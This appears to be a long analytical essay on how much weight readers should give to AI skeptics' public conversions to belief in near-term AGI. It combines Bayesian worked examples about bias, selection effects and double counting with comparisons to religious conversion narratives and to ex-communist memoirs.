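That advice depends on the set-up. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information* (2020) models a reader who combines reports from several sources to work out which of two events happened. The reader makes the fewest errors when the sources are fully biased against the event that seemed more likely beforehand, so a doubter should seek out enthusiasts. Both models support using biased sources, but neither supports a general rule about the direction of the bias.

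Voters seem to allow for bias in roughly this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that a newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat had less influence if the paper leaned left. According to Brown University's 2011 press release on the work, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias*, two surprising endorsements each won over about 3% of readers, while the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush won over less than 1%.

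These arguments assume that the audience knows which way the speaker leaned. Economists have examined what happens when it doesn't, in work on the saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have gone to China. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) argue that only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. They distinguish issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, where they can't. In their model, politicians know which kind of issue they face but voters don't. In Cukierman and Tommasi's *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998), voters are also unsure of the politician's ideology, so a surprising policy could mean that the facts had changed or that the politician was less hawkish than voters had thought.

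Readers of conversion stories have the same difficulty, and even a little uncertainty about whether a writer was really a skeptic weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose one in ten apparent skeptics is really an enthusiast, whose probability of announcing a conversion is 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.90 if it isn't. The chance of hearing a conversion story from an apparent skeptic is then 0.365 if AGI is near and 0.18 if it isn't. The ratio falls from 3 to about 2, and the reader moves to 34% instead of 43%. If half the apparent skeptics are enthusiasts, the reader moves only to 24%. Genuine skeptics rarely convert, so even a few enthusiasts make up a large share of the apparent converts. Looking up what a writer said five years ago is probably worth ten minutes.

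### Which conversions reach the reader

Letterie and Swank's policy maker chooses her adviser before the adviser says anything, whereas newspaper readers usually hear about a convert because the person has converted. Brooks learned about Hofstadter's change of mind from a newsletter headline, and no editor would have run a headline about Hofstadter keeping the same view.

This is a selection effect, and it can remove nearly all the value of a story. Suppose editors watch a group of skeptics, each with the same 0.30 and 0.10 chances of converting, and publish a story if at least one does. The reader learns only that someone in the group converted.

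| Skeptics the editors are watching | Chance of a story if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 | 20.1% |

With 50 independent skeptics, a conversion story is almost certain to appear whether or not the claim is true, so it is almost no evidence for the claim. Readers should hardly change their views, even if the convert is entirely sincere and the earlier doubt is well documented.

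The size of the group is a matter of judgement. Few people have thought about minds and machines for as long as Hofstadter, so his group might be five or ten, and his change of mind should still move a reader somewhat. Thousands of columnists and executives have dismissed AI at some point, so an essay by one of them that spreads because it is a good conversion story belongs near the bottom of the table, or below it.

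The share of skeptics who convert would be much more informative. Out of 50, the reader should expect about 15 conversions if AGI is near and 5 if it isn't. Each conversion multiplies the odds by 3 and each skeptic who stays put multiplies them by 0.78. If exactly ten convert, the reader should move from 20% to 39%. If exactly nine do, the reader should move *down* to 14%. Nine sincere and moving conversion stories could therefore be evidence against near-term AGI, for a reader who knew that the other 41 skeptics hadn't budged. (One conversion shouldn't really make so much difference. It does here because the example treats the probabilities as exact and the skeptics as independent.)

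The reader also has to account for people who moved the other way. If five of 50 enthusiasts recant in the year when ten of the 50 skeptics convert, the probabilities in the first table leave the reader at 18%, slightly below where they started. When people change their minds in both directions with no overall trend, there will always be some new believers to write about.

Nobody publishes these counts for columnists, though a survey that asked the same people the same question every year would come close. A simpler option is for a reader to pick a few thoughtful skeptics now and check what they think next year. If one of them converts, the reader can give that conversion its full weight, because the reader would also have noticed if that person had remained a skeptic.

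### Five converts and one source

Two or three conversion stories in a month can feel like a trend. How much they should move a reader depends on whether the skeptics changed their minds independently. If a reader starts at 20% and five skeptics convert independently, each multiplying the odds by 3, together they multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and take the reader to more than 98%. If all five converted because they read and trusted the same essay, and either all or none of them would have converted, their combined ratio is about 3 and the reader should stop at 43%.

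Bennington's philosophy dissertation, *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (2020), discusses Alvin Goldman's argument that if a group blindly follows a guru, the followers' agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman thinks another believer adds weight only if they reached the belief by a causally independent route, such as a different experiment.

The philosopher Boaz Miller objects that this is too strict. Experts often write consensus statements together, and a group that divides up the work can reach a better-supported answer than any member could alone. He would rather ask whether the agreement draws on several kinds of evidence and on methods with different background assumptions.

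Bayes' rule can account for both points. If a follower would have agreed with the guru regardless, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. An endorsement does add evidence when the follower has checked the guru's work and would probably have objected to a mistake, even though the idea came from the guru. Suppose such a follower would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Their endorsement then multiplies the odds by another 1.5, which raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 43% to 53%.

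Kurtz accepted Shumer's account almost without checking it, so someone who has read Shumer learns very little more about AI from Kurtz. Roose did more of his own checking, though his sources overlapped with Klein's.

Dependence can be harder to see when everyone has done their own testing. Suppose five programmers try the same new model on five different projects and all conclude that AGI is near. Their tests are fairly independent evidence that the model is good at programming, but they all assume that this skill extends to everything else. If that assumption is wrong, as Kahn argues, all five have made the same mistake, and adding a sixth programmer won't reveal it.

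### Counting the trigger twice

Suppose the reader has already heard about the event that changed the convert's mind, such as a new model solving a hard problem. They gave it a likelihood ratio of 3, which raised their belief from 20% to 43%. The next day they read a column by a skeptic converted by the same event. If they multiply by 3 again, they reach 69%. Unless the columnist noticed something the reader missed, the reader has counted one event twice and should have stayed close to 43%.

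The correct calculation has two steps:

new odds = old odds × ratio for the trigger × ratio for the reaction, given the trigger

The last ratio measures how much more likely the columnist was to react this way if AGI is near than if it isn't, *given that the event happened*. If the columnist knows only what the reader knows, the event explains the reaction equally well in both cases, and the ratio is about 1.

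This mistake is easy to make because a convert's story seems like news. A benchmark result comes out one week, and essays by people it impressed appear over the next two months. By then, the reader may have forgotten that they already took the result into account.

Readers can double count in a subtler way when a conversion story includes numbers. If a convert's credence in near-term AGI rises from 5% to 30%, their odds rise from about 0.053 to 0.43, so they have treated the new evidence as multiplying the odds by about 8. A reader who starts at 20% and applies the same multiplier ends up at 67%, more than twice as confident as the convert.

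The 67% figure is right if the reader's 20% came from entirely different evidence and the convert weighed the new evidence correctly. But the reader probably started higher than the convert because they had already seen some of what the convert has only just discovered. A skeptic who ignored AI until 2026 and then caught up on three years of progress in a weekend may have good reason to change their mind a lot, while a reader who followed the news throughout those years has little reason to change theirs in response.

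### When testimony still helps

A convert's testimony is most valuable to a reader who lacks the convert's access or expertise. If a skeptic at Anthropic changed their mind because of data on its unreleased models, their conversion would give the reader evidence they couldn't already have considered. It would lose most of that value once the data became public.

Expertise helps when the evidence is public but hard to interpret. Bennington argues that an expert's conversion can carry more weight than the same opinion from an expert who always held it, and proposes four things for a non-expert to check:

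- The expert still uses the same standards of evidence as others in the field.
- The expert seems to have changed their mind because of evidence.
- No bias seems to explain the change better.
- The expert makes new predictions from the new view, and they come true.

A reader who checks whether a convert's standards have changed would notice a skeptic who used to demand independent tests of AI systems and now accepts company demonstrations. That skeptic may have lowered their standards instead of finding better evidence. Successful predictions are harder to fake than the other signs, but few AI converts offer any that readers could check within a year or two.

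Bias is the hardest to judge, because the same behaviour can point either way. Bennington's example is the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has risked his reputation by arguing that an alien craft may have entered the solar system. His willingness to take criticism might mean that he has good evidence or that he likes the attention. Intelligence isn't a reliable sign that someone is unbiased either. Bennington cites a 2012 study by Keith Stanovich and colleagues, which found that cognitively sophisticated people were no less likely than others to see bias in other people while missing their own.

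Bennington also thinks that a convert has easier access to some of the evidence than unconverted colleagues do, because people who have always held one view find it hard to see things from the other. That seems true of many converts. But it is equally true of someone who used to believe AGI was near and no longer does, so it is a reason to listen to people who have changed their minds, but not to favour either side.

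A convert's expertise also has to cover the claim. Knuth can judge how hard a mathematical problem is, but that doesn't make him an authority on the labour market. *Religious Conversion, Transformative Experience, and Disagreement* (2018) points out that a conversion may change someone so much that their old peers can't easily tell whether they are still an equally good judge. The paper draws on Augustine to argue that reasoned argument should play a crucial role in deciding how much a religious conversion counts as evidence, for both the convert and others.

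The same approach works fairly well for AI. Readers who can follow Hinton's argument about copying weights should be moved only a little further by knowing that it impressed him. But most readers can't judge how hard Knuth's open problem was, so they have to rely on his word.

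## How does the story resemble religious conversion?

Churches had to judge converts by their word long before newspaper readers did. From the 1630s, many congregations in Massachusetts gave full membership only to people who could describe how God's grace had changed them, and existing members decided whether to believe the account. In *The Puritan Conversion Narrative* (1983), the literary scholar Patricia Caldwell found that many of these accounts ended with the speaker still anxious about being saved. That didn't necessarily count against them, because Puritans thought that a person with no doubts at all was probably fooling themselves. Kurtz announced a complete change of view and finished as an agnostic, and Puritans might not have held that uncertainty against him.

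### Older models

Paul is the most famous Christian convert. In the Acts of the Apostles, he is on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians when a light flashes around him and he hears the voice of Jesus. Within days he is preaching the faith he had persecuted. In his letter to the Galatians, Paul leaves out the light and the voice but dwells on the persecution, and he reports that churches in Judaea praised God because their old enemy had joined them. From the beginning, Christians were using a convert's earlier opposition to impress an audience.

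Augustine's *Confessions*, written around the year 400, is closer to the AI stories because much of it concerns arguments. He spent years with a rival sect, the Manichaeans, and then doubted that anyone could know anything. By 386 he accepted that Christianity was true but couldn't bring himself to give up sex and ambition. A visitor told him about two officials who had abandoned their careers after reading the life of a hermit. Soon afterwards, in a garden in Milan, he heard a child chanting "take up and read", opened Paul's letters and stopped hesitating. His conversion was thus partly prompted by a story about other converts, who had themselves been moved by a story. Kurtz's reaction to Shumer's essay is a more ordinary example of the same pattern. Augustine's account also raises the problem of memory, since the philosophical dialogues he wrote in the following months don't mention the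 garden, and some historians suspect that he shaped the scene later.

By the eighteenth century, many ordinary English people were writing accounts of their religious conversions. Bruce Hindmarsh describes the usual course in *The Evangelical Conversion Narrative* (2005): a careless youth, a growing sense of guilt, failed attempts to be good, and then relief. Many of the writers had heard or read other accounts before their own conversions, so they knew roughly what was supposed to happen. Similarly, a columnist who comes to believe in AGI in 2026 has probably read several columns by people who changed their minds earlier.

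William James contrasted sudden and gradual conversions in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), but he thought they were more alike than they seemed. Ideas can build up for years at the edge of a person's attention and then take over all at once, so a slow change feels sudden. This describes Hofstadter's long unease fairly well, and it may also explain how Hinton could "suddenly" change his mind because of a fact he had known for decades.

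Later researchers moved further from the Damascus model. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a contemporary approach that treats conversion as a gradual, rational process in which people actively search for something. On this view, even a religious conversion needn't be irrational, although people who call belief in AGI "religious" often mean that the belief is irrational.

### Four marks of a convert

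In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) looked for a way to tell converts from people who had merely joined a group. Snow had spent a year and a half among members of Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement that recruited energetically, and had noticed that some of them talked differently from the rest. He and Machalek concluded that converts can be recognized by how they talk and reason, and proposed four signs of a convert.

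On this view, a convert changes the whole framework through which they make sense of life, not just an opinion. Someone whose credence in near-term AGI rises from 5% to 30% hasn't converted in this sense. But people who call AI a religion presumably mean something this strong, so we can check how many of the marks of conversion appear in Roose's 2025 column.

Biographical reconstruction, in which converts reinterpret their past to fit what they now believe, is the easiest sign of conversion to recognise. A married couple told Snow that they had once thought they were happy and now saw that illusions had been hiding their true selves. A 16-year-old said that before she found the movement she had been "really a bum". Snow and Machalek think converts do this sincerely, although converts sometimes exaggerate their past or add events that never happened.

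In the Oman Observer copy of the column, Roose reconstructs his past views in two sentences, saying that he used to scoff and has come to believe he was wrong. He doesn't portray his former self as blind, and he even sympathises with people who see AI junk on Facebook and wonder how this could take over the world. Because he gives no dated examples of his scoffing, readers can't tell from the column whether he exaggerates it.

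Jasmine Sun, a writer who was helping Roose with a book about the race to build AGI, interviewed him for her podcast. In *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, she suggests that his books on evangelical students, young bankers and AI researchers are all about all-consuming communities. Roose sees the similarity but says that storyline "is not particularly genuine", because he didn't experience his career that way. He also describes reporting on a man whom YouTube had drawn to the far right. He looked for someone who would share his complete viewing history, because people don't reliably remember what they have watched. Roose therefore knows that people's accounts of their own past can be unreliable, though this doesn't prove that his is accurate.

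The next mark is a master explanation, a single cause that accounts for everything. The novelist Arthur Koestler wrote that when he became a communist, the universe fell into place like a jigsaw puzzle and every question had an answer. Converts to the Buddhist movement traced their troubles to themselves, whereas political converts more often trace theirs to the system. This mark doesn't fit Roose. He expects AI to affect the economy, military power and politics, but that is different from using it to explain everything. He gives more than one cause for AI's progress, including larger models and training in step-by-step reasoning, and names things that could stop it, such as a shortage of energy or chips.

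It comes a little closer to fitting some of the people he writes about. He told Sun that people at the leading labs often struggled to care about politics, hobbies or any book unrelated to AI. Many saw the world as one big project, with their own work as its culmination. But someone can be preoccupied with AI and still explain a divorce or an election in the usual ways.

Converts also resist comparisons between their belief and other people's. When a newcomer likened the Buddhist movement's recruiting to what Christians and Hare Krishnas do in the street, a member of several years insisted that they weren't the same. In his column, Roose contrasts AI with the early days of social media, and later uses social media as an example of a danger that people noticed too late. These comparisons are weak evidence that he differs from a convert, because Facebook isn't a rival creed. Snow and Machalek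 note that converts readily compare their experience to a birth or an explosion, and resist only comparisons with other systems of belief.

The interview is a much better test because the comparison there is with religion. As a student, Roose enrolled undercover at Liberty University, an evangelical college, to write his first book. He told Sun that he saw similarities between young people who are passionate about Jesus and those who are passionate about AI. Both can feel what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called "collective effervescence", the joy of being in a room with others who share a belief in something higher. Roose didn't think the match was exact, but he discussed it with interest and took no offence, so on this mark he does not resemble a convert.

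Finally, converts act as converts wherever they go. One member of the Buddhist movement, a tennis player, said that at his last two tournaments he had felt he was playing for world peace. Roose's column reads a little like a creed, with eight paragraphs in a row beginning "I believe". But he presents himself as a journalist who has talked to engineers, investors and researchers, and one column can't show how he behaves outside his work. He told Sun that as a student he and his classmates had spent a week in Daytona Beach preaching to drunken holidaymakers, and had saved about two of them. She joked that this was why he could now "AGI-pill people" and put up with the abuse online. "Exactly," he said. "I'm invincible now." Because this was a joke, and writing about AI is his job, it is impossible to judge whether he shows this last mark of conversion.

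"Adhesion" describes what Roose did better than "conversion". The historian A. D. Nock used the term for people who take part in a new religion while keeping "a foot on each side of the fence", and who treat it as a useful supplement to their old life. Roose's proposals, such as approving AI-designed drugs faster, suit someone in that position because he thinks they are sensible "with or without AGI".

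### Friends before beliefs

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) is a study of how people came to join a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The article disguises the names, but Greil and Rudy, who later reviewed this kind of research, identify the group as the early Unification Church. From early 1962 to mid-1963, Lofland and Stark spent time with the members and interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but hadn't joined. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15 of them.

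Their model has seven conditions, which together narrow the population to a handful of converts. All 15 converts met all seven. The table pairs each condition with the nearest equivalent for a journalist who covers AI.

| Condition | In the religious group | For a journalist covering AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tension | Frustrated hopes of wealth, learning, a good marriage or religious importance | The columns show none |
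| A religious approach to problems | Converts looked for causes in an unseen realm and knew little of psychiatric or political explanations | Roose looks to policy and engineering |
| Searching | They had tried one church or occult group after another | Journalists investigate many subjects for a living |
| A turning point | They had just moved, left school, been ill or lost a business | A new model may be a turning point for AI, but not for the writer's life |
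| A bond with a member | Friendship, marriage or instant rapport | Frequent contact with insiders, perhaps friendship |
| Few competing ties outside | Outside attachments were weak or absent | Editors, colleagues and readers often disagree |
| Intensive contact | Committed members typically lived together | Some writers live in San Francisco and meet AI researchers every week |

The fifth condition is the best-known part of the model. People became fond of members while they still thought the doctrine was odd, and Lofland and Stark write that conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The missionary who brought the message from Korea remembered that at first she couldn't agree with it intellectually but felt at one with it spiritually. Her first American convert was a housewife, followed by two of the housewife's neighbours, then one neighbour's husband, and then a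 man he worked with. A graduate student whom the researchers considered the most intellectual convert turned his life over to the missionary weeks before he had settled his objections. He said she kept answering his questions, so he was "beginning to close the holes".

Snow and Machalek's work is a reason for caution, because if converts reconstruct their pasts, researchers can't simply take their word for how unhappy they were before. The model's evidence for tension depends heavily on such accounts. The evidence about friendships and marriages is more reliable because it is easier to check with other people, although the researchers arrived after the first American converts had joined. They also built the model from the same people it explains. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, call it the most refined and widely cited model of its kind, but their article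 critically reassesses it. According to Breschel, Lofland later said he hadn't meant it for wider use.

Even so, the finding about friends may apply to writers who change their minds among AI developers. Klein heard from person after person in the labs and in government. Roose meets AI engineers and entrepreneurs every week in a city where, he says, AGI isn't a fringe idea, though he adds that few people elsewhere have heard of it. He also told Sun that people who leave a religion often say they miss their friends more than God. He said it was only a guess, but AI may attract some of these people because they crave a community built around an idea.

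The conversion model is hard to apply here because an AI developer can be both a friend and a source of information. The missionary's friends couldn't learn more about God's plans for 1967 by moving in with her, but a journalist who spends time with AI researchers may hear about an AI system before its release. A writer whose mind changes after close contact with insiders may therefore have learned something from them or picked up the beliefs of people they liked.

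The order of events would help show whether affection or information changed a journalist's mind. In the religious group, affection came before agreement. If a journalist's notes showed that their view of AI shifted after specific demonstrations but not during months of friendly socializing, information would be the better explanation. The columns don't give that much detail. It would also help to know whether reporters who dislike the people they cover reach the same conclusions.

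Readers may defer to AI researchers they have never met, preferring personal testimony to written argument as a Puritan congregation would have. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The magazine complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. It points out that others had given such warnings years earlier, including Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, yet the alarm in September 2026 followed Coxon's resignation.

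### Where the religious words come from

The phrase "Feel the AGI" is associated with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that he had led employees in chanting it at a holiday party. Later accounts place the chants at team meetings or, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, around the office. By the time of Roose's column, people in San Francisco were using "feeling the AGI" as an ordinary expression. It means roughly that someone who had accepted the argument for AGI now also senses that it is coming.

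"AGI-pilled" has less religious origins. In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, the hero takes a red pill to see the world as it really is, and internet users turned "-pilled" into a suffix for anyone who has come around to a view. It is unclear who first attached it to AGI. The suffix implies that the truth was there all along and that other people are still asleep, which is close to how many converts talk, but people also use it for everyday interests such as bicycles and tinned fish.

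Critics supply much of the religious vocabulary. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* opens by asking whether readers have heard the prophecy, compares those who profit from apocalyptic predictions to cult leaders, and calls Senator Bernie Sanders a "newly-converted doomer". The New York Times has described Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, as a kind of doomsday preacher. Technology companies have employed "evangelists" to promote their products since the 1980s, and people use "convert" and "believer" even about diets. The vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that anyone holds a religious belief. A chant led by the chief scientist is somewhat stronger evidence, because people chant together to strengthen a feeling.

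### Apocalypse and conspiracy

Some scholars see the resemblance in what people expect AI to do. In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil, whose forecasts had worried Hofstadter, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he found people who feel out of place in the present world, expect a new one, and hope to live there in better bodies. For the technologists, the better body is a machine that holds a copy of the mind. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council cites Geraci and adds that the order of events also matches, with upheaval coming before the new Eden.

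The anthropologist Beth Singler collected tweets whose writers called themselves "blessed by the algorithm" when a platform seemed to favour them. She argues that religious ways of thinking survive in supposedly secular talk about technology.

These readings suit Kurzweil much better than Roose. Roose says it may be too early to know whether AGI will be great or terrible, and in the meantime he wants, among other things, a modern power grid. But James's idea of a complete division between the old life and the new does appear in talk about AI, applied to history instead of to a person. Shortly before he left OpenAI, Sutskever said there would be "a before and an after".

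He said it to Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist who had reported on AI for more than a decade. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) argues that belief in AGI has the elements of a conspiracy theory: it can survive failed predictions, promises a better future to those who uncover a hidden truth, and offers salvation from the world's miseries. He says the parallel isn't exact and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real achievements.

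The essay traces the term "AGI" to 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested one. Legg had no clear definition in mind and didn't think he needed one. Definitions still vary, and Heaven thinks this makes the belief hard to refute. Roose's column supports this view. He predicts that people will argue about whether the first announced AGI is real, and says in advance that these arguments mostly won't matter.

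Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking among technologists, told Heaven about a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided that the dead had done something wrong. Heaven sees a parallel in the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model disappointed many enthusiasts, but they still expected AGI and moved their forecasts further into the future.

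The parallel is weaker than it looks. People who expect AGI in three years and then see a disappointing model should expect it later. The AI enthusiasts changed their belief in the direction of the evidence, unlike the immortals, who kept exactly the same belief after every death. Heaven would have a stronger case if forecasters always pushed the date back after bad news and never brought it forward after good news, or if the date stayed three years away for decades.

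Kelly Joyce, a sociologist quoted in the essay, sees the predictions about AGI as part of the technology industry's long habit of overpromising. She thinks this works because people readily believe that technology is better than they are. "It's a religion," she says of technology in general. If she is right, a columnist who falls for AGI is making a common mistake rather than joining a new religion.

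### Does the likeness count against the belief?

The story resembles religious conversion partly because anyone describing a change of mind has to say what they used to think, what happened and what they think now. Snow and Machalek say their type of convert isn't restricted to religion and could also appear in politics, work, psychotherapy or lifestyle. They also think everyone revises their own past, and converts just do it more. Of their four marks of a convert, Roose's column clearly shows only a trace of this revision. Roose lacks the two marks that would really set a convert apart, a master explanation and a refusal of comparisons.

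McKinnon complains that sociologists of religion have sometimes been "tone deaf" to the stories people tell them, treating those stories only as data about something else. The same could be said of critics who conclude that a columnist has had a religious conversion because the column describes a before and an after.

A belief with a religious origin can still be true. James made this point at the start of *The Varieties*, where he mocked people who thought they had discredited Paul by calling his vision a symptom of epilepsy. Every belief, including those of Paul's critics, has some cause in the believer's brain and history, so having a cause can't discredit it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar argument about predictions of doom. It says their closest precedent is Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, and that the effects on believers are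 remarkably similar, but it allows that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately.

That defence works for arguments but not for testimony. If Roose had come to believe that AGI was near only because he liked the people who believed it, he might still be right, but his testimony would give readers no reason to agree.

Palladium also observes that civilization has survived every predicted technological apocalypse so far. This should make people somewhat slower to believe the next prediction, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to write about a prediction of total destruction that came true.

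The other common reply is that events can test claims about AI. David Krueger, a researcher who thinks AGI may be about five years away, scoffed when MIT Technology Review suggested that this was an article of faith. He thought the skeptics were denying the obvious, though he conceded that no one knows for sure. He is right that many claims about AI are testable, such as whether a benchmark score will rise. But the contrast with religion is less sharp than he implies, because religious groups make testable claims too. One group predicted that God would restore the world by 1967.

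The important questions are whether the claim is specific enough to be wrong and whether its believers would notice if it were. Roose's most precise forecast is that one or more companies will *claim* to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. That is easy to check, but a company could make it come true just by announcing it. His more important claim, that people are losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence, has no date and no agreed test. Unlike the immortals of Arizona, though, he does name things that would slow progress down.

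Serious researchers once treated AGI as a joke, so Goertzel could reasonably feel vindicated now that it is respectable. He told Heaven about an event he had just attended in San Francisco on AI consciousness and parapsychology, including ESP and precognition. "That's where AGI was 20 years ago," he said. "Everyone thinks it's batshit crazy." But AGI became respectable largely because the machines got better, and there has been no comparable progress in telepathy.

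## How does it resemble political conversion and reversals on science?

Arthur Koestler, who felt the universe fall into place when he became a communist, left the party in 1938. He later contributed to *The God That Failed* (1949), by Crossman, Koestler and colleagues, the best-known book about losing faith in communism. In it, six writers describe how they came to communism and why they gave it up. Koestler and the novelists Ignazio Silone and Richard Wright appear as "The Initiates" because they had worked inside the party. The novelist André Gide, the American journalist Louis Fischer and the poet Stephen Spender appear as "Worshippers from Afar", although Spender had briefly been a member.

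The book grew out of arguments between Koestler and its editor, Richard Crossman, a British Labour MP. According to *The God That Failed ed. Richard Crossman* (2023), a post on the blog What I Just Read, Crossman asked him to describe what happened when he joined the Communist Party, "not what you feel about it now, but what you felt then". That would be good advice for anyone writing about how they changed their mind on AI, but Koestler found he couldn't follow it. In his essay he admitted that irony, anger and shame kept intruding. He was describing biographical reconstruction when he wrote that memory usually romanticises the past but does the opposite once someone has renounced a creed.

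These writers mostly describe losing a belief, while the AI columnists describe gaining one. A disappointed believer often has better evidence. Gide could visit the Soviet Union and compare it with what he had been promised, but a new believer in near-term AGI can only look at today's systems and guess what will follow.

### Kronstadt

In March 1921 sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, rebelled and called for Soviet power without Bolshevik dominance. The Bolshevik government crushed the revolt in under three weeks and executed at least 1,200 people. Fischer used the name for the event that finally turns a doubting believer against the cause. Until then, he wrote, a person may waver, or even reject the cause privately, "and yet refuse to attack it". His own "Kronstadt" was the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939, though he had already known about Stalin's purges for years.

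A Kronstadt differs a little from the trigger in most AI stories. Knuth says Claude's solution gave him a reason to revise his opinion. Fischer's Kronstadt changed what he was willing to say in public, long after his opinion had begun to change. Shumer's essay is closer to Fischer's account, because Shumer claims he gave his friends a polite version of his views before he spoke out.

People who had seen much the same events broke with communism at different times. Deutscher (1950), in *The Ex-Communist's Conscience*, compares ex-communists with Napoleon's former admirers. The Italian poet Ugo Foscolo turned against Napoleon after the peace of Campoformio in 1797, but Beethoven admired him for another seven years, until he learned that Napoleon was about to become emperor.

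The event that makes someone break with a belief may not be the strongest evidence they have seen against it. Suppose a communist is 90% confident that the Soviet Union is on the right course, or odds of 9 to 1, and four pieces of bad news each halve the odds. Their confidence falls to 82%, 69%, 53% and then 36%. They will probably remember the fourth piece as their Kronstadt because it took them below 50%, although the other three were equally informative. Similarly, the model that finally convinces an AI skeptic in 2026 may be no bigger an advance than the ones they dismissed in 2023 and 2024, and other people may reasonably find it unremarkable.

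Koestler didn't notice when he stopped believing in communism. Franco's forces jailed him during the Spanish Civil War, and he spent months expecting them to shoot him. When the British government secured his release, he wrote, "I did not know that I had ceased to be a Communist." He resigned from the party the following year. A newspaper columnist describing a similar change of mind might be tempted to choose a clearer moment.

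### Deutscher's inverted Stalinist

Isaac Deutscher, a Marxist historian whom the Polish Communist Party had expelled in 1932, reviewed the book in April 1950. In his view, the typical ex-communist begins as a heretic who attacks the party's leaders for betraying communism. Later he decides that communism itself was the mistake and becomes a renegade, who often defends capitalism with the hatred and disregard for truth he learned as a Stalinist.

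Deutscher calls this ex-communist an "inverted Stalinist". He still sees everything in black and white but has swapped the colours. As a communist he saw no difference between social democrats and fascists, and now he sees none between communism and Nazism. He has also transferred his belief in the party's infallibility to himself. Deutscher found a precedent in Coleridge, who had welcomed the French Revolution in his youth and later denounced a bill against cruelty to animals as "legislative Jacobinism".

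This portrait doesn't fit the six contributors very well. All of them stayed on the left, as What I Just Read notes, and the conservative editor Norman Podhoretz complained in a 1982 foreword that their anti-communism had too many reservations. Deutscher also held some of these reservations against them. When Fischer rejected both communism and capitalism, Deutscher dismissed his rejection of capitalism as a feeble way to save face. Deutscher recommended that ex-communists withdraw from politics and watch events with detachment, and it is hard to see what they could have written that would have satisfied him.

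But Deutscher's description is useful for asking whether a convert's way of reasoning changed along with their conclusion. A skeptic who used to dismiss every impressive AI result as a trick and now dismisses every failure as temporary is inverted in his sense. Roose isn't, since he names things that could slow AI down. Kurtz is perhaps a mild case, because he went from trusting a historical analogy to trusting one founder's anecdote, so his opinion changed much more than his method. Whether converts move too far is a separate question, which researchers can test with numerical forecasts.

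### Former Communists and ex-Communists

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt published "The Ex-Communists" in Commonweal in March 1953. Much of the essay is about Whittaker Chambers, a former Soviet spy whose evidence had helped convict Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury. In his memoir *Witness*, Chambers proudly called himself an ex-Communist, meaning someone who had known why he served communism and knew why he broke with it unconditionally.

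Arendt adopted his term as a criticism. She distinguished *former* Communists, who left the party and started new lives, from *ex*-Communists, who kept communism at the centre of their lives and made a public role out of having left. Silone once joked to the Italian party leader that the final struggle would be between the communists and the ex-communists. Chambers made much the same claim seriously in *Witness*.

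She thought ex-Communists kept other habits. They treated politics as a battle between good and evil and assumed that history was on their side. They also went on despising liberals as too stupid or cowardly to see, at first, that they were helping capitalism and, later, that liberal principles led to communism.

Two months later Arendt described a further problem in a letter to the philosopher Karl Jaspers, which the Brooklyn Rail reprinted as *A Letter from Hannah Arendt to Karl Jaspers* (2006). Nobody could tell whether a person had really broken with the party or was pretending, so the only proof people accepted was naming others they had met in the party 15 or 20 years before. Many of those named had merely sympathised with communism for a while when they were young and had since forgotten about it. Now they had to explain themselves in public too, so the number of ex-Communists kept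 growing.

People who write about AI face no threat of this kind, but their readers can't verify what they privately believe either. Editors who want converts may also encourage people with a few vague old opinions to present themselves as former skeptics.

Baehr (2014), in *The informers*, calls Arendt's distinction "problematic". One difficulty is that it sorts people by what they do with their past, which is little evidence of whether they are right. Chambers may have had every habit Arendt disliked and still have told the truth about Hiss. Her husband, Heinrich Blücher, who had fought in Berlin with the revolutionary Spartacus League, had no doubt that Chambers's allegations were correct. The American Mind's *Witness to a Crisis*, a defence of Chambers, says that Arendt caricatured him and that Hiss was a Soviet agent, which most historians now accept.

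Arendt admired former Communists who moved on, but one who never mentions the party leaves the public no better informed, and someone had to report the spying. Baehr points out that Arendt didn't make clear when, if ever, it is right to inform on fellow citizens in a constitutional republic.

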